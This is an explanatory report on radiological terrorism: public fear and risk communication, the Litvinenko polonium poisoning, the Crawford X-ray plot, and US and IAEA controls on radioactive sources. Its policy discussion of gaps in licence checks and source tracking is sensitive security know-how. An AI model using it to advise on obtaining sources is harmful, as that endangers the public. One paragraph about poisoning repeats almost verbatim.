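People's fear of radiation depends partly on where it comes from and why they are exposed to it. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, but the students ranked them 17th and the League's members 22nd. People accept radiation from a doctor who is trying to help them, whereas a dirty bomb offers them no benefit and somebody has set it off to hurt them.

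People cannot see, smell or feel radiation at the doses most of them would receive, so they have to rely on a meter and on the official who reads it. If an official tells a family that their dose adds 0.1 percentage points to their risk of fatal cancer, they cannot check it. Any cancer would take years to appear, and even 30 years later they could not tell whether radiation had caused it, because such a cancer looks like any other. They have to trust the official, and officials have sometimes been wrong. At Cikande, a minister gave assurances about exports after the FDA had already turned shrimp away.

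Slovic argued that ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than experts who count expected deaths, because they also care about fairness, consent and the chance of catastrophe. This is a good defence of people's values, but a weaker defence of factual mistakes, such as the belief among people near Bangkok that the victims' dead bodies were radioactive.

### How fear turns into harm

Frightened people who seek medical checks take up time that injured people need. At Goiânia, officials screened about 450 people for each one they found to be contaminated. If each check took five minutes, finding one contaminated person would take

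$$450 \times 5 = 2{,}250 \text{ minutes}$$

or nearly 38 hours of staff time. Goiânia did most of this in a stadium. In a hospital emergency department, the same queue could delay treatment for people with blast wounds.

Whether such a queue would form is disputed. *The Effect of Risk Communication on Public Behavior to Non-Conventional Terrorism* (Bodas, Ragoler and colleagues, 2021), which reports a randomised trial on the intentions of 1,802 Israeli adults, calls health officials' expectation that thousands would seek hospital treatment an "unsubstantiated assumption". The fearful crowds at Goiânia are some evidence for the assumption, but contamination there had gone unnoticed for two weeks, so it was fairly sensible to come and be checked.

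Flight from safe areas is better documented. In 1979, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, officials advised a few thousand pregnant women and young children to leave, and more than 100,000 people left. A healthy family in a car faces much less risk than the frail evacuees on whom Sandia's estimate of deaths is based. The greater danger is that these families' cars would fill the roads that ambulances need.

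Some people also harm themselves while trying to avoid radiation. Commentators on the 2011 Fukushima accident warned that worried people in low-risk areas might take preventive medicines with harmful side effects. The abortion at Samut Prakarn may be another example.

Avoidance can continue after the clean-up, as the most exposed families at Goiânia found. *Citizens' Communication Needs and Attitudes to Risk in a Nuclear Accident Scenario* reports a Swedish survey, answered by 2,291 of the 3,800 people invited, that found doubts about living in a decontaminated area. The survey asked separately whether people would worry about radioactive substances at home when measurements showed harmless levels, whether they thought the authorities could make the home safe, and whether they would stay. The distinction matters for a city's recovery because residents may believe the measurements and still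 move away, if only because they worry that future buyers won't believe them.

Lasting distress is harder to attribute to radiation. Yumiya and colleagues surveyed 2,130 people between 2013 and 2015 about how they followed the reconstruction after Fukushima. Those who relied on television, radio and word of mouth had about 2.6 times the reference group's odds of often feeling mentally tired or depressed. The odds were nearly as high for those who used every kind of source. The news may have worn people down, or exhausted and anxious people may have looked for more of it. Many had also been through an earthquake and a tsunami.

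### Londoners after the polonium poisoning

The best measurement of public fear after the deliberate use of radioactive material in a city comes from London. In November 2006, the Russian dissident Alexander Litvinenko died of polonium-210 poisoning, and investigators found contamination at several places, including a sushi restaurant and a hotel bar. For *Public information needs after the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko with polonium-210* (2007), Rubin, Page and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone and interviewed 86 people who might have been exposed.

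Of the 1,000 people, 117 (11.7%) thought their own health was at risk. The researchers found this surprisingly low, given how much people usually fear radiation. According to King's College London's *Litvinenko poisoning caused limited public concern* (2007), some people called the affair sinister or shocking, but more compared it to a spy story, and several mentioned James Bond. But in a city with nearly six million adults, 11.7% is about 700,000 people. If one in fifty of them had asked for a test, that would have been 14,000 tests.

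What people believed about the poisoning made a large difference to their fear. The survey reports this as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2.7 multiplies these odds by 2.7, which gives a probability of

$$\frac{2.7/9}{1 + 2.7/9} \approx 23\%$$

The last column of the table does the same sum for each belief, assuming that 10% of people without the belief felt at risk.

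| Belief | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Share who would feel at risk |
|---|---|---|
| It was terrorism, not espionage | 2.7 (1.5–4.6) | 23% |
| The target was the wider public, not one person | 5.9 (3.2–10.9) | 40% |
| It could affect people who had not been in a contaminated area | 3.2 (2.1–5.1) | 26% |

Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show whether believing in a terrorist attack frightened people or whether people who were already frightened were readier to believe in one. Either way, the calm in London is a poor guide to how people would react to a dirty bomb. The first two beliefs in the table would then usually be true, and the third would be partly true if wind carried contamination past the first cordon.

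Seventy-one percent of respondents recognised as correct the health authorities' main message, that people who had not been in a contaminated area faced no risk. Between 15% and 58% recognised each of the other official messages, yet 80% thought the response was about right. People may need to remember only one fact if they can use it to judge whether they are in danger.

The people who might have been exposed were generally satisfied, but would have liked to know more about their own exposure, their urine test results and what those results meant for their health. The authorities also ran a 24-hour telephone helpline and offered worried callers a call back from a specialist. *Polonium-210 poisoning in London* (2008) reports that of the 872 people called back, seven (less than 1%) could not be reassured. That is a good result for a cheap service, although people who phone an official helpline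 probably trust officials more than most people do.

### Testing messages before an attack

Researchers have also tested warnings in advance. Pearce, Rubin and colleagues (2012), in *Communicating with the Public Following Radiological Terrorism*, studied how people in Britain and Germany might react to a hidden radiological exposure device. They first presented the scenario to focus groups through mock newspaper reports and broadcasts. They then used national telephone surveys to measure what people intended to do and which beliefs went with those intentions. Finally, they made a video and a leaflet to correct the most common mistakes and showed them to new focus groups.

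People who misunderstood how likely they were to be exposed, or how exposure happens, worried more and were more likely to plan to do things that would hinder the health services. The last focus groups suggested that targeted explanations could correct both mistakes. Pearce and colleagues therefore recommend that health agencies explain how the radiation could reach someone and how far the danger extends, and that they prepare and test these messages beforehand.

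This fits what happened in London, where the best-known message was about geography. But focus groups are small, and what people say in them may differ from what they would do if their child were at a school near the cordon. The message for an exposure device is also simpler than for a dirty bomb, because nobody needs decontaminating. After a dirty bomb, officials would have to tell people with dust on their clothes to wash, without making everyone else afraid to go near them.

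In *The Impact of Communication Materials on Public Responses*, Rogers, Amlôt and Rubin used mock broadcasts about a dirty bomb in British focus groups. They wanted to test what they call "a common assumption", that informed people are more likely to follow official advice.

### Kensington Gardens, April 2026

In April 2026, a group calling itself Ashab al-Yamin posted a video claiming that it had attacked the Israeli embassy in London with two drones carrying "radioactive and dangerous carcinogenic chemicals". The video showed people in what looked like radiation suits launching drones, and the group used a caption in English, Hebrew and Arabic to warn the public to stay 900 metres away, according to Jewish News' *Police confirm investigation after video claims Israeli embassy targeted by drones*. The group had also claimed attacks on synagogues in Belgium and the Netherlands. Newsday (2026)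 reports that Israel's government suspected the group of links to an Iranian proxy.

On Friday 17 April, police closed Kensington Gardens, the park beside the embassy, to examine discarded items, including two jars of powder. The Metropolitan Police's *Statement on ongoing incident in Kensington Gardens* confirmed that nobody had attacked the embassy, said that some officers were wearing protective clothing as a precaution, and asked people to keep away. Specialist officers found nothing hazardous, and the park reopened, according to the force's *Kensington Gardens reopened following police search*.

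A circle with a radius of 900 metres covers about 2.5 square kilometres, 13 times the area of the 250-metre hot zone that American crews would set up after a real outdoor explosion. Neither police statement repeated the group's distance, which was sensible because repeating it would have let the group decide how much of London people avoided.

The statements also referred only to "dangerous substances", not to anything "radioactive". This caution was probably right until the specialists had finished. After that, it would have been better to say whether anyone had measured radiation, because people who had seen the video were worried about radiation in particular, and "non-hazardous" addressed that worry only indirectly.

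Police arrested three men over the following two weeks. They released the first without charge and bailed the second until July. They arrested the third, aged 31, on 29 April on suspicion of preparing an act of terrorism, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Third man arrested in Counter Terrorism Policing investigation into Kensington Gardens incident*. In October, prosecutors in a separate case told a London court that a handler known as "Ali", who police believe was working for Iran, might also be connected to the embassy incident. The Jewish Chronicle's *RAF Fairford ‘plot co-ordinated by handler working on behalf of Iran’* (2026) reports that they described the videos as propaganda suggesting an attack with a chemical weapon. The two men in court are charged over an air base, and the link to the embassy is only an allegation.

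The NRC's phrase "weapon of mass disruption" is fair as a contrast with mass destruction, but it makes the disruption sound like a fixed property of the weapon, when public fear can add a great deal to it or very little. In this incident, a video and two jars of harmless powder closed a large park, so some disruption doesn't require radioactive material, though the park soon reopened. The polonium in London was real but caused limited public concern, and the long closure in Seattle happened without mass fear.

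### Panic, advice and blame

Researchers who study disasters rarely find panic in the strict sense, meaning that people lose control of themselves and flee without regard for others, though emergency plans often assume it. People are frightened, but most still act sensibly given what they know. They commonly say, when asked beforehand about a radiological emergency, that they would phone their families, wash, go indoors and try to get home.

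Leaving shelter to collect a child from school could be dangerous if the route home crosses contaminated ground. A parent who has heard nothing from the school has a good reason to go, even if a planner may call it irrational. An order to stay indoors will probably work better if it includes news of what the school is doing.

Critics object that talk of panic lets planners blame the public for failures of communication, and evidence from Fukushima supports this objection. The official notices and the declaration of an emergency came between 15:42 and 19:03 on the day of the accident, but Japan's independent investigation commission found that very few of the residents who later had to evacuate knew about the accident. The commission surveyed 10,633 of them by post. In the towns of Futaba and Naraha, 40% had learned of the accident from their local authority or the police, compared with only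 10% in Minamisoma, Iitate and Kawamata.

The news media can also garble the advice. Tomkiv and colleagues examined 1,340 articles about Fukushima in European newspapers and found that journalists often confused dose with dose rate. The kiosk sticker at Cikande, for example, gave an hourly dose rate that was trivial for a short visit but not for a stay of several weeks. Readers would learn almost nothing about their risk from a report that left out "an hour".

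CDC (2024) calls clear, credible and timely information vital for reducing deaths, injuries and psychological harm after a radiation incident, but there is less direct evidence for this than the statement suggests. For *Effective strategies for communicating with the public about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear*, the UK Health Security Agency searched for studies of real emergencies published between 2011 and April 2024. Of almost 8,000 candidates, 12 qualified, nine of them about Fukushima. All 12 had possible biases, and most only described what had happened.

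In the summer of 2011, 1,560 residents of Soma, a city in Fukushima prefecture, attended seminars on radiation. *The Relationship between Media Consumption and Health-Related Anxieties* compared their answers just before and just after a seminar, and their concern fell. This is one of the more encouraging results, but the residents had all chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and a questionnaire given right after a talk can't show whether the effect lasted a month. Lower concern is also not always an improvement, since people in Goiânia would have been safer if they had been frightened of the radioactive powder two weeks earlier.

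Early advice is still worth giving. It takes little effort, and for some people the right action in the first hour, such as going indoors or taking off dusty clothes, will reduce their dose regardless of how it affects their mood. Nobody has established how best to teach this before an emergency. *How to inform the public about protective actions*, a research review by Gauntlett, Amlôt and Rubin, concludes only that such education "might help to shape behaviour". Some commentators on Fukushima warned that even well-meant comparisons can backfire, because people who hear that a dose is no worse than some familiar exposure may become afraid of the familiar exposure instead.

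## Hidden radiation sources and targeted poisoning

A dirty bomb spreads its radioactive material thinly, but hiding a strong source near people or poisoning one person keeps the material concentrated. A few people may then receive very high doses while almost everyone else receives very little. Because there is no explosion, nobody knows anything has happened until someone falls ill. In London in 2006, polonium killed the man it was meant for, and relatively few Londoners were worried about it afterwards.

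A radiological exposure device irradiates people from outside the body, so distance protects most of them, as it did the junkyard's neighbours at Samut Prakarn. A radioactive poison works from inside the body, so the victim can't move away from it. It also leaves traces on things that the poisoner and the victim touch.

A poison works from inside the body, so the victim can't move away from it. It also leaves traces on things the poisoner and the victim touch.

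| | Dirty bomb | Exposure device | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a high dose | Few people or none | People who spend time close to the source | The victim |
| What it contaminates | Streets and buildings | Nothing, if the source stays intact | Places the poisoner and victim have been |
| Likely first sign | The explosion | Illness, or a chance detector reading | Illness |

### Why doctors recognise it late

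Acute radiation syndrome can begin with vomiting and diarrhoea, which are far more often caused by an infection or bad food. More distinctive signs take longer to appear. Hair loss takes days or weeks, and a first blood test can look unremarkable because many blood cells already in circulation survive for days after the bone marrow stops making new ones. The count of one type of white blood cell does drop within a day or two of a large dose, but a doctor who does not suspect radiation has little reason to look for it.

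The National Academies expect that people might discover a hidden source only after patients seek help for reddened skin or radiation sickness, which would be a very slow way to find it. Comparing several patients helps doctors find the cause, as it did at Samut Prakarn, but in a poisoning there may be only one patient.

### The death of Alexander Litvinenko

Alexander Litvinenko was an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service, until it dismissed him in 1998 for publicly accusing it of illegal activity. He fled to London in 2000, criticised President Vladimir Putin from there, and became a British citizen in October 2006. He fell ill on the night of 1 November. The Litvinenko Inquiry's *Report into the death of Alexander Litvinenko* (2016), by the retired High Court judge Sir Robert Owen, reconstructs the next three weeks from medical notes and evidence from the people who treated him.

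An ambulance crew thought Litvinenko had a bug or flu and advised him to stay at home. When his wife, Marina, called another ambulance later on 3 November, it took him to Barnet Hospital, where doctors diagnosed gastroenteritis. Over the following days his blood counts fell and his hair began to come out. Around 9 November Marina asked whether someone could have poisoned him, explaining that he knew dangerous people, but a consultant told her it was unlikely.

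The doctor who took over on 13 November came close to the answer when he thought Litvinenko looked like a leukaemia patient after intensive chemotherapy and whole-body irradiation. Staff tested for radiation with a Geiger counter on 15 November and found nothing, because polonium-210 gives off mainly alpha particles, which do not get out of the body. On 16 November a poisons unit suspected thallium, a toxic metal, and the hospital started Litvinenko on Prussian blue, the drug that doctors had used at Goiânia to remove caesium.

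Litvinenko moved to University College Hospital on 17 November. Doctors there gradually came to doubt the thallium diagnosis because he had relatively little thallium in his blood and no significant nerve damage. On 21 November the poisons unit advised them to consider radioactive substances, and samples went to the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. Its first test showed polonium, but at a meeting the next day police officers and scientists attributed the reading to the plastic bottle that had held the sample. A second test confirmed the polonium on the afternoon of 23 November, and Litvinenko died that evening.

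Recognition therefore took 22 days, longer than at Goiânia or Samut Prakarn, even though two well-equipped hospitals were treating a man who believed he had been poisoned. It might have taken even longer. Owen was sure that the same two men had tried to poison Litvinenko with polonium on 16 October. Litvinenko was sick that evening but recovered within a couple of days, and nobody investigated.

The delay gave police time to interview Litvinenko over three days in hospital, and he named the men he had met on 1 November. But the two men Owen later held responsible had already left Britain, and hotel guests and staff had been using contaminated rooms for three weeks.

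### Contamination across London and abroad

Police and health officials examined more than 60 places, including restaurants, offices, aircraft and a football stadium. Gill reports in *Decontamination of polonium traces from Litvinenko case presented a mammoth task* that about 50 locations in London were contaminated. *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006* (2011) reports that 11 places were contaminated enough to present a health risk.

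Public health teams identified people who might have taken in polonium at each place and offered them urine tests. The Health Protection Agency's *Polonium-210* (2010) gives the results for 753 people. The doses in the table are committed doses, the total the material will deliver over the years it remains in the body.

| Result | People |
|---|---|
| Below the level that suggested polonium from the poisoning | 614 |
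| Above it, dose under 1 mSv | 86 |
| Above it, dose from 1 mSv to just under 6 mSv | 36 |
| Above it, dose of 6 mSv or more | 17 |

The highest dose was about 100 mSv, twice what American rules allow a radiation worker in a year and too low to cause acute radiation syndrome. Even if all 17 people in the last row had received that much, and everyone else the most their row allows, the doses would add up to about

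$$17 \times 0.1 + 36 \times 0.006 + 86 \times 0.001 \approx 2 \text{ sieverts}$$

At 5% per sievert, this gives 0.1 extra deaths from cancer in the whole group.

Nearly one in five of those tested had taken in some polonium, though the teams had picked people who were likely to have been exposed. Contamination was common among staff and customers of one hotel bar, some hotel service staff, and people who lived in or visited the family home. Nurses were more likely to have taken in polonium than other staff who cared directly for patients. They had looked after Litvinenko without knowing what was wrong with him, so a faster diagnosis would probably have reduced their doses, if only slightly.

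Many of the people at risk had gone home to other countries. Shaw, Anders and colleagues (2010), in *The international follow-up of individuals potentially exposed to polonium-210 in London 2006*, traced 664 people from 52 countries and territories. They classed 157 as having higher exposure but received urine results for only 48, nine of which were above the reporting level. In the United States, about 17 of some 160 people chose to be tested, according to CDC's *Information about public health issues related to Polonium-210 contamination*. Shaw and colleagues concluded that significant contamination was unlikely in anyone living overseas. This is plausible given the low doses in London, but they had no results for most of the higher-exposure group.

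There were also traces in Hamburg, where one of the two suspects had stayed just before the poisoning. *Radiation Protection Measures during the Investigation* reports that 53 people gave urine samples there. The highest dose was about 1 mSv, in a toddler, and the German authorities saw no need for further medical measures.

Cleaning was simpler than in Seattle, where caesium closed a building for almost two years. Detergent removed much of the polonium from hard surfaces, and a coat of paint or varnish could seal in the rest, because alpha particles cannot get through it. Crews had to smash the enamel off some hotel baths with hammers. They stored contaminated furniture, since polonium-210 has a half-life of 138 days and less than a fifth of it remains after a year. The worst-affected hotel, the Millennium in Mayfair, took 19 days to clean in March 2007. Officials did not know the total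 cost that summer, but one told Gill that the income a hotel loses during a long closure far exceeds the cost of cleaning.

### Who was responsible

When Owen wrote that he was "sure" of something, he meant that it met the standard of proof used in criminal trials. His other findings meant only that something was more likely than not.

He was sure that two Russians, Andrey Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, poisoned Litvinenko, that they intended to kill him and that they acted on behalf of others. He found a "strong probability" that the FSB directed Lugovoy. He also found that Nikolai Patrushev, then head of the FSB, and President Putin had "probably approved" the operation.

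The evidence of state involvement heard in public was circumstantial. Neither man had a personal grudge against Litvinenko, but the FSB regarded him as a traitor. The type of poison pointed to a state body rather than, say, a criminal gang. Several other opponents of Putin had died violently or in suspicious circumstances. Russia refused to extradite the suspects, and Putin gave Lugovoy a state honour in March 2015, while the Inquiry was hearing evidence. Owen thought that the honour showed approval of the killing, but that Russia's treatment of the two men afterwards could not by itself prove the state had ordered it.

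Owen also relied on secret government evidence. The finding about Putin is the least certain. The independent expert on Russia, Professor Robert Service, thought it "inconceivable" that Patrushev would not have known about an FSB operation of this kind, but was much more cautious about how closely Putin supervised Patrushev. Lugovoy and Kovtun declined to testify.

In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion, ruling that Russia had violated the right to life both through the killing itself and by failing to investigate it properly, as Yönt reports in *European Human Rights Court Issues Judgment in Litvinenko Case*. Russia called the British inquiry one-sided but gave the court no details of an alternative account. It has always denied involvement, according to DW's *Court finds Russia responsible for Litvinenko killing* (2021). Neither suspect has stood trial in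 Britain. On the twentieth anniversary of her husband's death, Marina Litvinenko was still calling for Putin's regime to face trial in Russia, according to Euronews' *Putin emboldened by West's inaction over Litvinenko murder, widow says* (2026).

It is hard to tell what the government changed because of the Inquiry. Owen's only recommendation concerned the secret evidence, and he did not expect the government to publish it.

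Litvinenko may not have been the first victim. The Litvinenko Inquiry heard about two men who died in Russia in 2004 with symptoms like his. Roman Tsepov, who was said to have been a go-between for politicians and organised crime in St Petersburg, lost his hair and his immune system failed. Lecha Islamov, a Chechen commander serving a prison sentence, lost his hair and developed huge blisters. The physicist Norman Dombey suggested that someone had tested radioactive poisons on them. No laboratory results have been published, so this remains a suspicion, and Owen warned that the evidence of state involvement in most such deaths was circumstantial. Litvinenko's own death might also have stayed unexplained if he had died a week earlier, before anyone sent samples to the nuclear laboratory.

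### Glendon Scott Crawford

Glendon Scott Crawford, an industrial mechanic from New York state and a member of the Ku Klux Klan, wanted to use an X-ray machine to give Muslims a lethal dose of radiation. He was the first person convicted under the "dirty bomb" law that the US Congress passed in 2004. X-ray machines contain no radioactive material and produce radiation only while switched on, so the device he planned was much closer to an exposure device than to a dirty bomb, although prosecutors charged it as a radiological dispersal device.

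In April 2012 Crawford asked Jewish organisations to pay for the machine, describing its targets as enemies of Israel. He then drove to North Carolina to ask senior Klan members for money. People he had approached alerted the authorities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced to 30 Years for Plot to Kill Muslims*, and undercover FBI agents posed as businessmen with links to the Klan. The agents eventually gave him a device they had already made safe. He had scouted mosques and an Islamic centre and school, and considered the White House as a target.

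A jury convicted him on all three counts in August 2015. The first count carried at least 25 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The judge sentenced him to 30 years, followed by supervision for life. His accomplice, Eric Feight, pleaded guilty to providing material support to terrorists and was sentenced to eight years and one month.

The trial left little doubt about what Crawford intended, but it is much weaker evidence of what he could have done without the FBI, which provided the device. He had spent months looking for money and equipment, and only government agents supplied what he wanted.

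### Whether radiological weapons kill

Litvinenko's death shows that radiological weapons can kill. He received a concentrated dose of polonium, while the traces scattered around London gave 139 other people doses too small to make them ill. Radiation from a dirty bomb would still probably kill few people or none, provided the material spreads out.

One proven killing and two suspected ones are too few to estimate how often such killings happen, especially since some victims may have died misdiagnosed. In all three cases the target was an individual. The only attacker known to have succeeded probably had a state's support. Owen did not believe that Lugovoy and Kovtun knew exactly what substance they were handling, so whoever sent them probably had the expertise. A small group without such support would be in a position more like Crawford's.

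The finding of zero early radiation deaths in Sandia's New York scenarios therefore cannot be applied to a hidden source. An evacuation map doesn't help people who don't know they are being exposed, and they may receive a dose every day until a doctor asks why several patients who work in the same building have falling blood counts.

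## How radioactive sources are controlled and how they go missing

The polonium that killed Litvinenko probably came from a state. Someone without a state's help would more likely need a source that belongs to a hospital, a university or a company. Whether they could get one depends largely on how well the owner guards it and whether the regulator knows where it is.

### The Code of Conduct

The main international standard is the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which the IAEA's board approved in 2003. It covers sources in categories 1 to 3. Under the Code, each country should have an independent regulator, license the people who hold sources, and keep a national register of at least its category 1 and 2 sources. Before exporting a category 1 or 2 source, a country should make sure that the buyer is legally allowed to receive it.

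The Code is not a treaty, so a government that tells the IAEA it intends to follow the Code breaks no international law if it then does not. NTI, an American non-profit that compares countries' nuclear security, still urges countries to pass basic laws against stealing sources, which implies that some have none.

The United States endorses the Code. Its own rules divide sources where the Code's register does, with much stricter controls on categories 1 and 2 than on category 3.

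### The life of a source in the United States

An American hospital that wants a strong source first needs a licence from the NRC or, in the 40 states that have taken over most of this work, from the state. If the regulator doesn't know the applicant, it sends inspectors to the site before issuing a licence. The seller must then check that the licence covers the type, form and quantity of material. For category 1 and 2 sources, the seller must check this with the regulator or through the NRC's online verification system.

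Licence holders must report each transfer of a category 1 or 2 source to the National Source Tracking System by the end of the next business day. The system has tracked these sources from manufacture or import to disposal since 2008.

While the hospital has the source, it must follow security rules known as Part 37. The NRC created these rules to replace the orders it had issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (NRC, 2013). The rules apply to 16 radioactive substances in category 1 and 2 quantities. Owners must investigate the background of anyone who has unescorted access, monitor the secure area continuously and coordinate with the local police. Anyone who ships a category 1 source must monitor the shipment continuously and notify the states along the route. Anyone who ships a category 2 source must track the package and agree on a latest arrival time with the recipient.

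At the end of a radioactive source's working life, its owner should return it to a supplier or send it to a disposal site. This is the weakest stage of control because the owner can usually delay doing so.

The National Academies found in 2021 that the number of category 1 and 2 sources in the United States had grown by about 30% in 12 years, roughly 2.2% a year. Growth has probably slowed since then. The NRC counted more than 77,000 sources in 2020, and its latest figure is about 80,000. At the earlier rate, the number would have reached nearly 88,000 by 2026. Around 960 licence holders have these sources, an average of 83 each.

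### Why category 3 became disputed

Owners of category 3 sources must lock them up, watch them while they are in use and keep an inventory. Part 37 does not apply to these sources, and no national register lists them. As a result, the NRC cannot easily work out how many there are or where, according to GAO's *High-Risk Radioactive Material* (2023).

The NRC bases its security rules on whether radiation from a source could kill people within months or seriously injure them. GAO objects that this ignores economic damage, which could reach billions of dollars even with a category 3 source. The National Academies share this objection and recommended in 2021 that the NRC start tracking category 3 sources.

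NRC staff considered this in 2017 and decided that the risk did not justify the cost. GAO puts that cost at about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, or about $27 million over ten years, and notes that the staff did not put a figure on any benefits. Sandia's lower estimate of the losses from an attack on New York was $24 billion, so tracking would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of an attack over those ten years by

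$$\frac{27 \text{ million}}{24 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.11\%$$

If the chance of an attack without tracking was 1%, tracking would have to prevent about one attack in nine to pay for itself. If the chance was 0.1%, tracking would not pay for itself even if it prevented every attack. Nobody knows the real chance, so this calculation cannot settle whether tracking is worth its cost, but it shows that tracking could be worthwhile even if an attack is very unlikely.

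The main argument against tighter rules is that hospitals and companies would have to pay for them, and some might stop offering a treatment or service. The NRC says it considers whether a new requirement would impede medical care or the inspection of bridges and roads. It would impose a measure essential to security whatever the cost, but it weighs the cost of other measures. The argument is a serious objection to making a small clinic install alarms and investigate its staff, but a much weaker one to a national register or to making sellers check with the regulator before a sale, since neither changes how a hospital treats its patients.

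### Undercover tests and the NRC's response

GAO has tested the licensing system in undercover investigations reported in 2007, 2016 and 2022, and found weaknesses each time. In the latest, its investigators passed the licence checks of two American sellers and bought category 3 material that they had no right to own. They refused the deliveries, and the material went safely back to the sellers. The investigations show that the checks can fail, but three are too few to show how often a criminal would succeed.

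In 2019 the NRC revised the checklists that inspectors use when they visit unknown applicants, which met one of GAO's recommendations. In July 2022 it alerted sellers and state regulators to the latest findings and reminded them how to recognise a fraudulent licence.

The NRC still does not require sellers to verify category 3 licences in much the same way as those for categories 1 and 2, the change that GAO considers most urgent. A draft rule, *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability*, would have required this, but the commissioners split 2–2 on it in March 2024, with the fifth seat vacant, and it lapsed. GAO found that the NRC had taken no further action by March 2026. The NRC had also postponed its work on security features for the licences, work that it now expects to finish in early 2027. A bill introduced in February 2025 would force the NRC to track category 3 sources and tighten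 the licence checks, but GAO reported a year later that the bill had not advanced.

In its defence, the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability* cites a task force of 14 federal agencies and one state organisation, which found "no significant gaps" that agencies were not already addressing. GAO replies that the NRC chairs this task force and that every task force report since 2006 has reached the same conclusion. GAO's argument is stronger, because the NRC itself agreed in 2022 that the weakness in licence checks needed timely action.

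The NRC has proposed loosening Part 37 for the stronger sources under the same May 2025 executive order that led it to review its dose rules. The table shows four of the proposed changes in the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026).

| Requirement | Now | Proposed | Estimated saving over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher training in security | Every year | Every three years | $70.9 million |
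| Checking that category 2 sources are present | Every week | No fixed interval | $32.1 million |
| Repeating background investigations | Every ten years | Not required | $5.4 million |
| Coordinating with local police | Every year | Every three years | $1.2 million |

Together these would save about $110 million, or around $11,000 a year for each licence holder. Owners would still have to repeat the training after a significant change to their security, and contact the police if a change to the site made the material more vulnerable.

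The case for dropping the repeat investigations is fairly good. According to the NRC, none has led an owner to withdraw anyone's access since the requirement began in 2013. However, they happen only every ten years, so most staff can have had only one.

The case for dropping the weekly check is weaker. The NRC argues that many category 2 sources are in daily use, so their owners would soon notice a loss. A crew that X-rays welds every day would, but nobody would soon notice the loss of an old source that has sat untouched for a year. The check was meant to limit how long an insider's theft could go unnoticed, and federal security officials still see insiders as a key vulnerability. Without the check, owners would still have to monitor for unauthorised access and removal.

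The existing rules remain in force for now. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an American think tank, gives 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.

### What the trafficking database shows

Since 1993 the IAEA has collected governments' reports of radioactive material outside regulatory control in its Incident and Trafficking Database. The database had recorded 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025, according to figures released in March 2026. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 359 of them, or about 8%, probably involved trafficking or malicious use and that 3,147 probably did not. For the other 1,120, governments did not supply enough information to tell. If all of those also involved trafficking or malicious use, the share would be 32%.

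That is very unlikely, because most of the known traffickers were opportunists with little planning or technical skill. They mainly wanted money, and some tried to sell harmless material as radioactive, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). A few cases in the past decade looked better organised, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded.

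The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts. About 55% took place during authorised transport, and nearly 70% of those in the past decade did. Many news reports then give a confusing figure for what is still missing. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), for example, puts it at more than 59% of the transport cases, "about 400 incidents". But 400 is roughly the number of all the transport cases:

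$$730 \times 0.55 \approx 400, \qquad 400 \times 0.59 \approx 240$$

The material is therefore still missing in about 240 transport cases. The 59% does not cover the roughly 330 thefts that happened elsewhere.

Most of the missing sources are probably weak. According to a Japanese summary by JAEA, governments reported 20 thefts in 2024. Of these, 18 involved sources in categories 4 and 5, and 10 of those sources were still missing. The sources in the other two thefts, in categories 2 and 3, were both recovered. This is only one year's data, but it fits the IAEA's view that thieves often take a device for its resale or scrap value.

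Transport thefts are also rare compared with the number of shipments. The IAEA estimates that 20 million shipments of nuclear and other radioactive material take place each year. Four hundred reported thefts in 33 years is about 12 a year, or one for every 1.6 million shipments at today's volume. The true rate must be higher, since governments don't report every theft.

Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything in 2025. A country with no entries may have lost nothing, failed to notice a loss or chosen not to report it. The yearly totals are also hard to interpret. Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reports of older incidents. A change in how one country reported incidents caused a similar jump in 2006 and 2007.

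Incident counts also depend on what each agency includes. The NRC recorded 4,356 "nuclear materials events" in the United States from 2013 to 2023, more than the 4,243 incidents that the IAEA had recorded worldwide over three decades. The NRC's figure includes many events other than losses and thefts, so the difference does not prove that other countries are hiding incidents. The IAEA's database helps show how material goes missing, but it gives only a minimum for how often this happens.

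### Sources that nobody uses any more

The accidents at Goiânia, Delhi and Samut Prakarn each began with an old source that its owner no longer needed. American owners have little reason to dispose of such sources quickly. The NRC requires disposal only when they are ending all their licensed activities at a site. Storage is cheap, while disposal is expensive and owners have to pay for it after the source has stopped being useful. NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Implementation Plan for the Radiation Source Protection* (2025) quotes the task force's finding that many users prefer to store old sources, potentially until they close the whole facility. The task force also warned that the longer a source goes unused, the more likely it is to end up unsecured or abandoned.

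Waiting does not always make the problem smaller. Americium-241, which companies use to study rock around oil and gas wells, has a half-life of about 433 years, so after 50 years in a storeroom

$$(1/2)^{50/433} \approx 92\%$$

of it remains.

Some owners cannot dispose of their sources even if they are willing to pay. The United States has no permanent disposal route for americium that came from abroad, so NNSA does not collect it. GAO asked the NRC to examine options for more secure storage, but GAO reported that the NRC had not acted by April 2025. The NRC says that its rules already allow owners to store the material safely and that finding a permanent solution is mainly NNSA's job.

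Returning a source to its supplier is often simpler, and under NRC rules a returned source does not count as waste. But the supplier may have gone out of business, or may be in another country whose laws do not allow the return.

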